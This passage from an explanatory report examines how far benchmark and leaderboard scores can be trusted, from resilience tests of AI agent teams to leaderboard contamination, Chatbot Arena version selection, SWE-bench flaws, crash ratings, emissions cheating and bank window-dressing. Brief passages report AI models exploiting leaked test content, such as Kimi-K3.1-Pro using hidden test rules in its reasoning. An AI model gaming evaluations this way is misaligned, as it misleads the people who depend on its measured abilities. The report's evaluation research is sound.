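With five agents, the claim would die out in both topologies. With 100, it would still die out in the star but spread quickly in the mesh. The model assumes that an agent reads 99 messages as attentively as four, which is doubtful, so it can't replace testing a large team. One faulty agent also makes up a third of a three-agent team but only 1% of a 100-agent team.

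Results for older models may not apply to newer ones either, though the advantage of a hierarchy has held across several models. When Huang and colleagues repeated the maths test with o1-mini, a model trained to reason before it answers, the hierarchical systems lost 18 points with AutoTransform and 4 with AutoInject, while the linear systems lost as many as 64.

Predictions of the best team topology have been less dependable. Kim and colleagues' formula correctly predicted the best topology for 87% of the configurations not used to fit it, but it was wrong for all three newer models. Comparisons can also become impossible to repeat when a developer withdraws a model. In February 2026, Anthropic withdrew Claude Sonnet 3.7, one of the models in the first version of the study.

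### How many tasks a comparison needs

If a team solves a share *p* of *n* tasks, the 95% confidence interval extends about 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*) on either side. For 10 successes in 20 tasks, this is 22 percentage points, so the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 28% to 72%. With 100 tasks, the margin is still about 10 points. A perfect score on a small test is also weak evidence, because a team that fails 14% of the time would still solve every task in a 20-task test about 5% of the time.

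Repeating the same tasks reduces the margin of error less than adding new ones. Xie and colleagues ran each of 20 tasks three times in every attack setting. At a rate of 50%, the margin would be 13 points if all 60 runs were independent and 22 points if the three runs of each task always had the same outcome. The actual margin is somewhere between these two values.

Telling two teams apart takes even more tasks. Suppose one team still solves 80% of its tasks after a planted fault and another solves 85%. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% significance level, researchers need the following number of tasks per team:

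*n* ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.80 × 0.20 + 0.85 × 0.15) ÷ 0.05² ≈ 900

These must be tasks that the team can solve when there is no fault. If the team solves only half of the tasks, researchers have to start with about 1,800. Camel with DeepSeek-V3 solved 33% of its shopping tasks, so it would need about 2,700, but the benchmark had 251.

Giving both teams the same tasks can reduce the number needed. If the teams' outcomes differ on 15% of the tasks, about 470 shared tasks are enough. Larger differences in success rate also take far fewer tasks to detect. For example, around 200 tasks per team can distinguish 80% from 90%.

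Leaderboards draw attention to the highest and lowest scores, which makes chance differences look larger. Suppose ten teams each have a true retention rate of 80%, and researchers test each team on 100 separate tasks. The highest and lowest scores will differ by about 12 points on average, even though all ten teams are equally resilient.

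## What happened to machine-learning leaderboards

Testing on more tasks reduces chance differences between agent teams, but a popular leaderboard leads developers to try many versions of a system and keep the ones that score well. Their training data may also come to include the test questions. Scores can then rise without improvement on tasks outside the test. Resilience benchmarks for agent teams are too new to show how often this happens. Other machine-learning leaderboards have a longer record, and researchers have checked several by running the ranked systems on new tests.

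### New images for old benchmarks

ImageNet and CIFAR-10 are collections of labelled photographs, and a model's score is the share of test photographs it labels correctly. By 2019, developers had spent almost ten years comparing models on the same test images. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, collected new images from the same sources and gave human labellers the same instructions as before. They then ran existing models on 10,000 new images for ImageNet and 2,000 for CIFAR-10. These are some of the results:

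| Benchmark | Model | Original images | New images | Rank, original → new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | PNASNet | 82.9% | 72.2% | 1 → 3 |
| ImageNet | ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 21 → 21 |
| ImageNet | AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 64 → 64 |
| CIFAR-10 | PyramidNet with AutoAugment | 98.4% | 95.5% | 1 → 1 |
| CIFAR-10 | Wide ResNet | 95.9% | 89.7% | 16 → 14 |
| CIFAR-10 | Random features | 85.6% | 73.1% | 31 → 31 |

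Every model lost accuracy on new photographs, about 11 to 14 percentage points on ImageNet and 3 to 15 on CIFAR-10. The ImageNet loss is equivalent to roughly five years of progress. The original scores were therefore a poor guide to the new ones, although the original ranking was a much better guide to the models' relative accuracy. PNASNet fell from first to third, but its accuracy matched the new leader's to one decimal place.

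One possible explanation is that developers had fitted their models to the old test images. Later models would then have lost the most, because their developers had more results to learn from. Recht and colleagues found the opposite. On CIFAR-10, a model's accuracy on the new images was roughly

new accuracy = 1.69 × original accuracy − 72.7

A lead of 5 points on the old images therefore became about 8.5 points on the new ones. Leads on ImageNet also grew, by a factor of 1.11. The researchers think the new images were a little harder. When they kept only the easiest candidate images, the models regained their original ImageNet accuracy almost exactly.

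Better models may not cope better with harder images, even though their leads grew. The best CIFAR-10 model's error rate nearly tripled, from 1.6% to 4.5%, while that of the weakest model in the table less than doubled, from 14.4% to 26.9%. The better model is still well ahead by either measure.

### Competitions with a hidden ranking

Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning competitions, has a similar check: it splits each test set into a public and a private part. During the competition, entrants see only their scores on the public part, and the private part decides the final ranking. If entrants fit their models to the public part, their private scores should be lower than their public scores.

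Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues (2019), in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, compared the two scores in 120 competitions with at least 1,000 entries each. Of the 34 competitions scored by accuracy, most had an average difference within 2 percentage points in either direction, about what chance would produce. Five had larger differences. One of these had not split its data properly at random, and the other four had very little test data. In one of those four, the data came from only seven people.

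The best entries are the most likely to have exploited the public part, so the researchers also looked at the top 10% separately. For these, the two scores differed by at most about one point in the four competitions with the most entries. The researchers suggest using at least 10,000 test examples to protect against this kind of overfitting. The largest of MAS-FIRE's three task sets has 400 tasks.

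Roelofs and colleagues chose not to study changes in rank, because many entries have nearly equal scores and can change places by chance. Even so, winners of a public ranking have sometimes placed lower on the private one. *Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* (2020) describes a Kaggle competition on detecting the Higgs boson, with almost 2,000 participants. The team that led the public ranking finished eighth. It had adjusted its settings semi-automatically to raise its public score.

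Something similar happened on a leaderboard for search systems. *MS MARCO* (2021) estimated that the best system on 5,793 public queries would come third or fourth on a private set. This estimate is rough because the private set had only 45 queries. In both cases, a place near the top was some evidence of a system's quality, but first place was less meaningful.

### Maths problems that no model had seen

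Language models learn from huge amounts of text, much of it from the web, so their training data can easily include published test questions. In *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) tested how much this had raised scores on GSM8K, a popular set of maths problems. They hired people to write 1,205 similar problems, called GSM1k, and kept them private.

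The researchers took care to match the difficulty of the new problems to that of the old ones. When people were shown four old problems and one new one, they picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, barely better than the 20% expected from guessing. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.4 new problems or 4.1 old ones. So if models did worse on the new problems, it was probably not because those problems were harder.

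Some models lost up to 8 percentage points of accuracy. Almost every version of Phi and Mistral lost accuracy, while the leading models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic lost little or none. Models that were more likely to reproduce GSM8K problems tended to lose more, with a rank correlation of 0.6, which suggests that they had partly memorised the test.

Two models with the same GSM8K score could therefore differ by several points on the new problems in GSM1k. This difference mattered most among some little-known models near the top of a public leaderboard, many of which did substantially worse on GSM1k. Even models that had clearly overfitted could still solve new problems. Phi-2 scored 6 points lower on GSM1k than on GSM8K but solved more than half of the new problems.

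### Retests from 2026

All three retests are out of date, since the newest models they cover are from 2024. *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (Xiao and Cheng, 2026) reanalysed results for 47 open models on original and reworded questions from four benchmarks. The rankings on the original and reworded questions had a correlation of 0.997, and no model moved more than three places. With newly generated questions, the correlation was still 0.972.

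Their method can detect a distorted ranking. When they added two models that other researchers had deliberately trained on GSM8K's test questions, those two fell 10 and 17 places on the reworded questions. Leaked questions change a ranking when they help some models much more than others, which was rare among these 47 models.

However, a correlation across 47 models of very different abilities can be high even if models with similar scores swap ranks. The models, which include Llama 2 and Qwen1.5, are also too old to show what developers do now.

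A newer study, *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026), tested two recent models on 89 programming tasks from the DeepSWE benchmark, and then on versions of them with changed requirements or starting code. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash fell from 75.8% to 62.5% and Kimi-K3.1-Pro from 83.8% to 68.0%. Kimi stayed ahead, but its lead shrank from 8.0 points to 5.5. Some of the drop may have occurred because the changed tasks were harder, since the comparison did not include a difficulty check like the one for GSM1k.

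The same study found more direct signs of leakage in another programming benchmark. One task asks for a four-part piece of music without specifying each voice's range. When the researchers asked Kimi-K3.1-Pro to list its instructions, it included all four vocal ranges that the hidden test checks. In ordinary attempts, a judge model found such hidden rules in Kimi-K3.1-Pro's reasoning on 9 of 63 tasks, compared with 1 of 63 for the previous version.

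The researchers also examined four base models, which are language models before the training that turns them into assistants. They gave each model a few solved examples and one test question, and let it keep writing after its answer. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base went on to write out other test questions word for word, with their answers. In this way it reproduced 96% of HumanEval, a set of programming problems. The researchers then recalculated each model's average over 20 benchmarks, with no credit for leaked questions:

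| Base model | Original average | Average without credit for leaked questions |
|---|---|---|
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base | 85.2 | 68.6 |
| MiMo-V2.5-Base | 80.0 | 75.0 |
| Hy3-preview-Base | 79.9 | 78.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base | 78.0 | 76.5 |

ERNIE falls from first to last, but this doesn't show that it would come last on new questions. The second average counts every leaked question as wrong, even those the model could have solved without having seen them. On GSM8K, the published figures imply that ERNIE solved about 92% of the leaked questions and 86% of the others. On OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, it solved about 99% and 97%.

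If the remaining questions were new to the model, memorisation added only a few points on these two benchmarks. But a model can have memorised a question without reproducing it in this experiment, so its score on the remaining questions may also be too high. Only a test with new questions could show how ERNIE compares with the others.

### Publishing the best of many entries

A developer can also get a misleadingly high score without seeing any test questions, by entering many versions of a model and publishing only the best result. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) investigated this on Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors ask a question, receive answers from two unnamed models, and vote for the better one. The site turns these votes into a score for each model.

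Singh and colleagues found that some companies could test several versions privately before choosing one to publish. Between January and March 2025, they identified 27 private versions from Meta, which was about to release its Llama 4 models, and 10 from Google. They found none from university laboratories.

The gain from luck alone is easy to calculate. Suppose a company tests *N* equally good versions, and each score has an independent, normally distributed error with standard error σ. On average, the highest score will exceed the true value by *c*σ, where

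*c* = *N* ∫ *z* φ(*z*) Φ(*z*)^(*N*−1) d*z*

Here φ is the density of the standard normal distribution, and Φ(*z*) is the probability that a single score's error is below *z* standard errors. The integral covers all *z*.

To find a realistic standard error, we can use an experiment by Singh and colleagues. They entered two identical copies of a model, which scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models in between. The margins of error were about 21 points, which implies a standard error of about 11. The expected gains are then:

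| Versions tested | Excess in standard errors (*c*) | Excess in Arena points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 6 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 13 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 17 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 22 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 25 |

The highest-scoring of 27 equally good versions would therefore be rated about 22 points too high. A 22-point lead implies only a small difference in quality, since the leading model should win about 53% of votes against its rival. But where many models have similar scores, 22 points can move a model up several places.

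The same would happen on a resilience leaderboard. If a developer tested 27 versions of an agent team on separate sets of 100 tasks, and each version would solve 80% of such tasks on average after a planted fault, the best score would be about 88%.

Real versions also differ in quality, so a company can gain more from testing several than luck alone would give it. Singh and colleagues entered two versions of a larger model that had both done well in internal tests. The versions scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine other models in between. One passage of their paper reports a simulated gain of about 50 points from testing 20 versions, while another reports about 100 points from testing 10. Luck alone would add about 21 points with 20 versions, so even the lower figure must come mostly from differences in quality between the simulated versions.

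LMArena, which runs the leaderboard, disputed the study, saying that it publishes scores only for models that companies release, so a company can't simply report its highest score from private testing. This is a reasonable answer to the part of the gain that comes from luck, provided the released model's score relies on new votes. A version that was lucky in testing would then fall back towards its true score.

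New votes would not remove the advantage of choosing the version that Arena visitors like best. Whether that choice improves the product depends on how closely those visitors' preferences match other users' needs. The published model also has to be the one that was tested. In April 2025, LMArena said that Meta should have made it clearer that its Llama 4 entry was customised to appeal to voters, and announced that it would update its rules.

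Private testing also gives companies more data about what visitors ask. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all the Arena's data, while 83 models with downloadable weights together received about 30%. To see how much such data could help, they trained three copies of a small language model on different mixtures. They then used a judge model to compare the copies with Llama-3.1-8B on 500 questions from the Arena, and also tested them on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam:

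| Share of Arena data in training | Wins on Arena questions | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The share of wins more than doubled, but the MMLU score didn't improve, so the better result on Arena questions was not a sign of broader knowledge. It may still reflect real improvement at answering the kinds of questions visitors ask, which MMLU was not designed to measure. Some of the researchers work for Cohere, which enters its models in the Arena, so they had an interest in the outcome. However, anyone could repeat the test with identical copies.

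### Leaked and defective programming tests

SWE-bench Verified uses hidden tests to check whether an agent's software repair works. OpenAI released this version of the benchmark in August 2024, and other companies soon used it to advertise their models. Eighteen months later, OpenAI called it increasingly contaminated and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead (*Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*, 2026).

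OpenAI had also audited 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems. *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks* (Buntz, 2026) reports that 59.4% of the audited problems had flawed tests, which is about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark. The audit doesn't show that most of the benchmark was defective, because OpenAI chose problems that models often failed.

Some of these tests reject correct repairs, for example because they require a detail that the task description never mentions. If all 82 rejected correct repairs, an agent that repaired everything properly would score about 84%. A model that had memorized the expected repairs from its training data could score higher, so a higher score near the top of the leaderboard might reflect memorization instead of better programming.

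Tests can also accept bad repairs. The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected* (2026) describes a METR study in which four experienced developers, who maintain three of the software projects in the benchmark, reviewed 296 repairs by AI agents. They would have rejected about half of the repairs that passed the tests.

The reviewers approved only 68% of human repairs that the projects had already accepted, so METR adjusted its results for this strictness. After the adjustment, the share of acceptable AI repairs was still about 24 percentage points lower than the benchmark score.

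The models in this study did improve. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude 4 Opus, for example, the reviewers' complaints shifted from repairs that didn't work to poorly written code. But improvement was about 9.6 points a year slower when measured by the reviewers' decisions than by the benchmark, though METR considers this trend less certain than the overall gap. The reviewers also judged GPT-5's work to be significantly worse than that of Anthropic's models.

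SWE-bench Pro, the recommended replacement, soon faced doubts as well. In May 2026, VentureBeat compared its scores with those on the new DeepSWE benchmark. The leading models were within 30 points of one another on SWE-bench Pro but spread over 70 points on DeepSWE. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 39% on SWE-bench Pro and 0% on DeepSWE.

VentureBeat suggests that some models had benefited from easier and possibly leaked tasks. Haiku's 39% would overstate its ability if the old tasks had leaked, but it could be an accurate score for easier work if the new tasks were just much harder. To separate these explanations, researchers would need new tasks of the same difficulty as the old ones, as in GSM1k.

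By November, DeepSWE had become the familiar benchmark, and the DeepSeek and Kimi models lost 13 and 16 points on changed versions of its tasks. Ganhotra (2026) points out in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* that researchers had warned about leaked questions and wrong reference answers for years before OpenAI retired SWE-bench Verified.

### Artificial and natural disturbances

Benchmarks for image-model robustness are the closest parallel to resilience benchmarks for agent teams, because both measure how well a system copes with disturbances. Researchers often create the disturbances themselves, for instance by adding noise, blur or simulated fog to a photograph. As with planted faults, success against artificial disturbances may not carry over to natural ones.

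*Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori et al., 2020) tested 204 models under 213 conditions. The natural changes included new photographs of the same kinds of objects, unusual viewpoints, and small differences between neighbouring video frames.

Models that recognise ordinary photographs better usually recognise changed ones better too. The researchers therefore compared each model's accuracy on the changed photographs with the accuracy they would expect from its score on ordinary ones. They call the difference effective robustness.

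Recht and colleagues fitted a line for ImageNet that predicts a model's accuracy on new images from its accuracy on the original ones. A model with 75% accuracy on the original images should score about 1.11 × 75 − 20.2 = 63% on the new ones. Suppose a developer trains such a model to cope with blur, and its accuracy on blurred photographs rises from 40% to 55%. If it still scores 75% on the original images and 63% on the new ones, the training has not helped with natural changes. If it scores 66% on the new ones, which is 3 points above the prediction, its effective robustness is 3 points.

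Taori and colleagues found that robustness to artificial changes in images often gave little or no robustness to natural ones. A ranking of models by resistance to blur or noise could therefore be accurate for those disturbances but a poor guide to performance on new photographs.

Training on larger and more varied collections of images did improve robustness to natural changes in several cases, although a large gap remained. Recht and colleagues had also found that improvements in ordinary accuracy carried over to new photographs. Developers often made models more reliable by improving them in general, while special training against artificial disturbances helped less than its scores suggested.

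Researchers could test agent teams the same way. They would first measure how often teams with a given ordinary score recover from natural errors, then check whether teams that do well against planted errors recover from natural ones more often than their ordinary scores predict.

### Defences that only beat the test

Another branch of robustness research studies deliberate attacks, in which someone calculates tiny changes to an image that make a model mislabel it. Many researchers have published defences and reported high accuracy against the attacks known at the time. When others designed attacks for those particular defences, many of the defences lost most or all of their apparent protection.

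A common reason was that the defence had disabled the usual method of finding harmful changes without making the model less sensitive to them. An attack normally follows the model's gradients, which indicate how each small change to the image would affect the answer. Some defences made the gradients useless, so the standard attacks failed, but an attacker could still find harmful changes another way.

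A filter for agent messages could have the same weakness. If it detects a benchmark's planted errors by their writing style, it will stop those errors but may miss the same false claims when they are worded differently.

*RobustBench* (2020) introduced a leaderboard to make claims about robustness easier to check. It tests image models with AutoAttack, a fixed set of strong attacks, so that developers can't make their model look good by choosing a weak one. It excludes some kinds of defence that make these attacks unreliable. It also accepts evidence from attacks designed for a particular model, which is needed because a defence can do well against the fixed set and still fail against a new attack.

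RobustBench is the most widely used benchmark of its kind, according to *VanillaBench* (2026). But it lists only models built to resist attacks, so readers can't see how much ordinary accuracy those models lose. *VanillaBench* adds ordinary models for comparison and finds that the newest robust models come closer to the ordinary models' accuracy than early robust models did. The gap is still substantial, especially on harder image sets such as CIFAR-100.

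## What happened to safety and performance ratings in other fields

The retests of machine-learning leaderboards compare one test score with another, but in some other fields researchers can compare a score with outcomes outside the test, such as road deaths. They have found cases ranging from real improvement to outright cheating.

### Predicting protein structures before anyone publishes them

A protein is a chain of small units called amino acids that folds into a particular shape. CASP, the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction, has tested methods for predicting these shapes every two years since 1994. Laboratories that have just determined a shape, or soon will, give the organisers the protein's amino acid sequence but keep the shape unpublished, so research teams can't train on it. The teams submit their predictions by a deadline, and independent assessors compare them with the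 measured shapes.

CASP's main score is the average of the percentages of amino acids that a prediction places within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms (ten-millionths of a millimetre) of their measured positions. On the hardest proteins, the best team's typical score rose from about 40 in 2016 to nearly 60 in 2018 and 87 in 2020. AlphaFold, a system built by Google's DeepMind, achieved the 2018 and 2020 scores.

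AlphaFold also did well outside the competition. In *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (2021), John Jumper and colleagues at DeepMind tested it on about 3,000 protein chains whose shapes became public after its training data ended. Its typical error was about 1.5 ångströms, compared with about 1 in CASP. Thomas Terwilliger and colleagues, who did not work for DeepMind, later compared its predictions with laboratory measurements of about a hundred proteins. The predictions typically differed from the published shapes by 1.0 ångström, while two laboratory measurements of the same protein in different crystals differed by 0.6. The predictions were therefore good, but less reliable than an experiment.

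This record shows that CASP's scores measured real progress, but not that CASP caused it. Over the same years, researchers published many more protein sequences and structures to learn from, and machine learning improved, both of which could also have contributed.

### Crash ratings and deaths on the road

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American organisation funded by insurers, crashes new cars and publishes ratings of good, acceptable, marginal or poor. By 2012, almost every model had a good rating in the institute's older frontal test, yet people were still dying in frontal crashes. IIHS therefore added the small-overlap test, in which a quarter of the car's width, on the driver's side, hits a rigid barrier at 40 miles per hour.

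In *IIHS small overlap frontal crash test ratings and real-world driver death risk*, Teoh and Monfort (2023) compared driver death rates across the ratings. For each rating, they divided the number of drivers killed by the number involved in police-reported frontal crashes, adjusting for the car's type and weight and the driver's age and sex. According to IIHS's *Small overlap front crash rating program delivers real-world benefits* (2023), drivers of good-rated vehicles were 12% less likely to die than drivers of poor-rated ones.

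Careful drivers may prefer cars with good ratings, which would make those cars look safer than they are. Using rates per crash instead of per car on the road removes part of this effect, because these rates don't depend on how often each group crashes. They are still affected by how fast people were driving when they crashed and whether they wore seat belts.

The size of the effect is another reason for caution. Earlier IIHS research found that small-overlap crashes made up about a quarter of the frontal crashes that killed or seriously injured people in the front seats. If they also cause about a quarter of drivers' deaths in frontal crashes, and a good rating helps only in such crashes, then better design would have to prevent nearly half of the small-overlap deaths to reduce the total by 12%. That is possible, but other improvements in the same cars may account for some of the difference.

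Studies of the institute's other tests had similar results. In its side test, a barrier shaped like the front of an SUV or pickup hits the driver's side. *IIHS side crash test ratings and occupant death risk in real-world crashes* (Teoh and Lund, 2011) found that drivers of good-rated vehicles were about 70% less likely to die in a driver-side crash than drivers of poor-rated ones. The evidence for the older frontal test is less consistent. *Relationships of frontal offset crash test results to real-world driver fatality rates* (2005) found generally lower death rates for good-rated vehicles than for poor-rated ones, but the rates for the two middle ratings did not always fall in between. The ratings were therefore more useful for separating the best cars from the worst than for ranking those in the middle.

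IIHS estimates that its tests have saved nearly 50,000 lives. For each of five tests, its researchers compared death rates in vehicles rated good with those in other vehicles. IIHS was evaluating its own tests, and it attributed the whole improvement to them, although manufacturers would probably have made some of the same changes anyway because of new laws or competition.

As manufacturers improved their designs, the small-overlap rating became less informative. About a tenth of vehicles were rated good at first, and nearly all are now. When many vehicles have earned the top rating on a test, IIHS has repeatedly introduced a harder test or one for a different kind of crash.

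### The side that nobody tested

For its first few years, the small-overlap test covered only the driver's side. This allowed a direct comparison of tested and untested protection in the same car. IIHS took seven small SUVs that all had a good rating on the driver's side and ran the same test on the passenger's side. Gardner Web's *IIHS May Add "Small Overlap" Crash Test for Passenger Side* lists the results:

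| Passenger-side rating | Vehicles |
|---|---|
| Good | Hyundai Tucson |
| Acceptable | Buick Encore, Honda CR-V, Mazda CX-5 |
| Marginal | Nissan Rogue, Subaru Forester |
| Poor | Toyota RAV4 |

The RAV4's passenger door opened, and the Rogue's door hinge pillar tore off. The Forester and the CX-5 looked the same on both sides from the outside, but the barrier pushed much further into the passenger's side. IIHS's *Small overlap gap* suggests that their manufacturers had used different or slightly thicker material on the driver's side only.

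Because the two sides belong to the same car, differences between buyers or model years can't explain the gap. The improvement on the driver's side was real and protected the driver, who is present in every crash, but the rating was a poor guide to how well the car protected someone in the passenger's seat.

IIHS also ran the older frontal test on the passenger's side of the CR-V and the RAV4, and both did as well there as on the driver's side. Becky Mueller, an engineer at the institute, suggested this was because many models are sold around the world, and countries that drive on the left run the test on the other side of the car. Manufacturers seem to have strengthened both sides when both were tested.

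In 2017, IIHS introduced a passenger-side rating and made a good or acceptable result a condition of its top award for 2018. The Auto Channel's *IIHS Crash Ratings Mid-size Cars* (2017) reports that 10 of the first 13 midsize cars were rated good, compared with one of seven SUVs. Vehicle type may explain some of this difference, since IIHS had not tested older midsize cars the same way.

### Cars that were cleaner in the laboratory

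Until 2017, European manufacturers measured a new model's fuel use and carbon dioxide emissions in a fixed laboratory procedure dating from the early 1990s. They could choose and pay the laboratory, and could legally prepare the car to lower the result, for example by fitting tyres that roll more easily. Governments based car taxes on the results and could fine manufacturers whose average emissions were too high.

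The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research organisation, compared the official figures with records of actual fuel use for more than a million cars in its *From Laboratory to Road* reports. Emissions on the road were about 8% above the official figure for cars from 2001 and about 39% above it for those from 2017. Over that time, the official average fell by about 30%. The fall on the road was therefore much smaller:

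1 − (0.70 × 1.39 ÷ 1.08) ≈ 10%

About two thirds of the reported improvement did not occur in real driving. Part of the gap arose without manufacturers exploiting the test. For example, the laboratory procedure left the air conditioning off and used gentler acceleration than real drivers do. But these causes already existed in 2001, so they can explain the growth of the gap only if driving or equipment changed a lot. The researchers attribute most of the growth to manufacturers increasingly exploiting loopholes in the procedure.

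Volkswagen went further and broke the law by installing software in its diesel cars that recognised the conditions of a laboratory test and switched on the full emission controls only then. Researchers at West Virginia University discovered the gap between laboratory and road emissions by driving three diesel cars in California with portable instruments on board. In their 2014 report, two Volkswagens emitted between 5 and 35 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides on the road, although both had met the limit in a laboratory. The third car, a BMW, mostly stayed within the limit on the road too, so the limit was achievable.

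The European Union has since introduced a more realistic laboratory test and a road test for nitrogen oxides. New cars also record their fuel use. In 2024, the European Commission reported that petrol and diesel cars registered in 2021 emitted about 20% more carbon dioxide than their official figures. For plug-in hybrids, actual emissions were about three and a half times the official figure, largely because owners charged them less often than assumed in the test. Test results can therefore be misleading even without any tampering with the car.

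### Compilers that knew the benchmark

The Standard Performance Evaluation Corporation (SPEC), an industry consortium, publishes sets of programs for comparing the speed of computers. Manufacturers run the programs themselves and submit their results. They also supply the compiler, which translates each program into instructions for the processor and can make it run faster. Because manufacturers know the programs in advance, they can add an optimisation to the compiler that speeds up one of the programs and almost nothing else.

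This happened with SPEC's first benchmark set, from 1989. One of its ten programs, matrix300, spent 99% of its time on a single line of code, and a new compiler made it run about nine times as fast. SPEC's overall score is the geometric mean of the ten speeds, so this one change multiplied the score by the tenth root of 9, an increase of about 25%, even if the other nine programs ran no faster. SPEC removed matrix300 from its next set.

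The optimisation itself was useful. It rearranged the work to make better use of the processor's fast memory, and the same technique speeds up many other calculations. The score was misleading mainly because it gave a tenth of the weight to a program very unlike most others.

In 2024, SPEC invalidated more than 2,600 results from certain versions of Intel's compiler. SPEC found that the compiler used prior knowledge of one benchmark program's code and data to speed up that program in a way that would rarely help other software, which its rules forbid. Making one program in ten 50% faster raises the overall score by only about 4%, but that can be enough to overtake a competitor. The invalid results had been public for up to two years, and some buyers had presumably relied on them.

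### How regulators score a bank's importance

Banking offers the closest parallel to a resilience score for teams of agents, because regulators there try to measure how much one bank's failure would harm the others. The Basel Committee, which sets international banking standards, introduced such a score after the 2008 financial crisis. A bank with a high score must finance more of its business with capital, the shareholders' money that absorbs losses, to make it less likely to fail.

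The score combines 13 indicators, such as the bank's size, its lending to other financial firms and its derivatives, which are contracts whose value depends on something else, such as an interest rate. For each indicator, the regulators divide the bank's amount by the total for a sample of about 75 large banks. They then take a weighted average of these shares and express it in basis points, or hundredths of a percent. Naylor, Corrias and Welz (2024), in *Banks' window-dressing of the G-SIB framework*, give the resulting requirements:

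| Score in basis points | Extra capital, as a share of risk-weighted assets |
|---|---|
| 130–229 | 1.0% |
| 230–329 | 1.5% |
| 330–429 | 2.0% |
| 430–529 | 2.5% |
| 530–629 | 3.5% |

Most of the indicators record the bank's position on the last day of its financial year, so a bank near a threshold has a good reason to shrink briefly. Suppose a bank has a score of 234 and holds 10% of all the derivatives in the sample, which have a weight of 6.67% and so contribute about 67 points. If the bank alone cuts its derivatives by 10% for that day, its score falls by about 6 points to 228, below the threshold. With risk-weighted assets of €500 billion, it then needs €2.5 billion less extra capital, and it can rebuild its position in January.

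If every bank made the same 10% cut, no bank's share or score would change. When only some banks make the cut, the others' shares rise, so a bank that changes nothing can end up with a higher requirement. The ECB (2023) points out that some banks gain from this and others lose.

### Banks that shrink at the end of the year

Banks have reasons besides the score to shrink in December. Their customers may want fewer transactions around the holidays, and some taxes and other regulations depend on year-end figures. Researchers therefore have to show that the score itself changes what banks do.

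*Behind the scenes of the beauty contest* (Behn, Mangiante and colleagues, 2019) studied 97 euro-area banks between 2014 and 2017, using quarterly data to estimate what each bank's score would have been at other times of the year. In the fourth quarter, scores fell by 0.3 points at ordinary banks, 3.4 points at banks that have to report their indicators, and 11.6 points at reporting banks officially classed as globally important. Large banks differ from small ones in many ways, so the study also compared the reporting banks with one another. Those near a threshold reduced their scores by about 8 points more than the rest.

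Naylor and colleagues used a larger sample of 70 banks in 16 jurisdictions, with quarterly data from 2010 to 2022. They compared banks just below a threshold, which had the most to gain, with banks that were further away or already above one. Before the extra capital requirements began in 2016, the two groups behaved similarly at year-end. Afterwards, the banks just below a threshold reduced their derivatives much more. Taxes or holidays can't easily explain this difference, because they don't depend on how close a bank is to a threshold. Banks that gained nothing from a lower score, because their national capital requirement was stricter than the international one, also tended to shrink less.

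*Arbitraging the G-SIB framework* (Naylor, Corrias and Welz, 2024) estimates that the scoring system caused about half of the year-end fall in derivatives, or €30 trillion in contracts, which is 3% to 5% of the world total. These are notional amounts, the sums used to calculate the contracts' payments, and banks have far less money than this at risk.

The euro figure is less certain than the share. To measure a dip, Naylor and colleagues add the fall from the third quarter to the later rebound and divide by the average of the two neighbouring quarters:

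[(*Q*3 − *Q*4) + (*Q*1 − *Q*4)] ÷ [½ × (*Q*3 + *Q*1)]

If a bank has 100 units in both neighbouring quarters and 90 at year-end, the measure gives 20%, although the bank shrank by 10%. If the researchers converted this measure directly into euros, the €30 trillion would be double the correct amount. The share of about one half would stay the same, because both amounts would be doubled.

The two studies differ on the details. Behn and colleagues found no significant year-end fall in derivatives, which is the firmest result in the later study by Naylor and colleagues. They found a clear effect of repos, short-term loans backed by securities, for which Naylor and colleagues consider their own evidence weaker. They also found a somewhat stronger effect among banks just above a threshold, while in the later study it was strongest just below. Some of these differences may arise because the studies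 covered different banks and years, and Behn and colleagues had only eight banks classed as globally important. In both studies, however, banks near a threshold shrank more, and Pliszka and Schlam (2025) found the same in a worldwide sample. In their data, globally important banks cut their exposures at year-end by about twice as much as other banks and reversed the cuts early the next year.

These temporary cuts seem to have lowered requirements for up to 13 European banks between 2014 and 2020 and kept three from being classed as globally important, according to an estimate by Garcia and colleagues that Naylor and colleagues cite.

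The IIF (2024), an international association of financial firms, disputes the evidence. It argues that a bank has little chance of controlling its score, because the score depends on what other banks do and each indicator has only a small influence. This is a fair objection to the idea that banks can hit an exact target, but a bank doesn't need to hit one if it leaves a margin, and Naylor and colleagues observe that the banks with the largest cuts seem to leave one.

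The score may also have led banks to make lasting changes, which would be closer to its purpose. *G-SIB denominators and scores dynamics* (2024) found that globally important banks had lost market share in some activities, gained it in others, and adjusted their business roughly as the rules encourage. *Effect of the GSIB surcharge on the systemic risk* (Migueis and Peirce, 2025) found only limited evidence that banks manage their activities to avoid higher requirements. Even a lasting fall in a bank's score would not prove that its failure would do less harm. Such failures are rare, so researchers can compare the year-end score with figures from the rest of the year much more easily than with the damage it is supposed to predict.

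### What the regulators did

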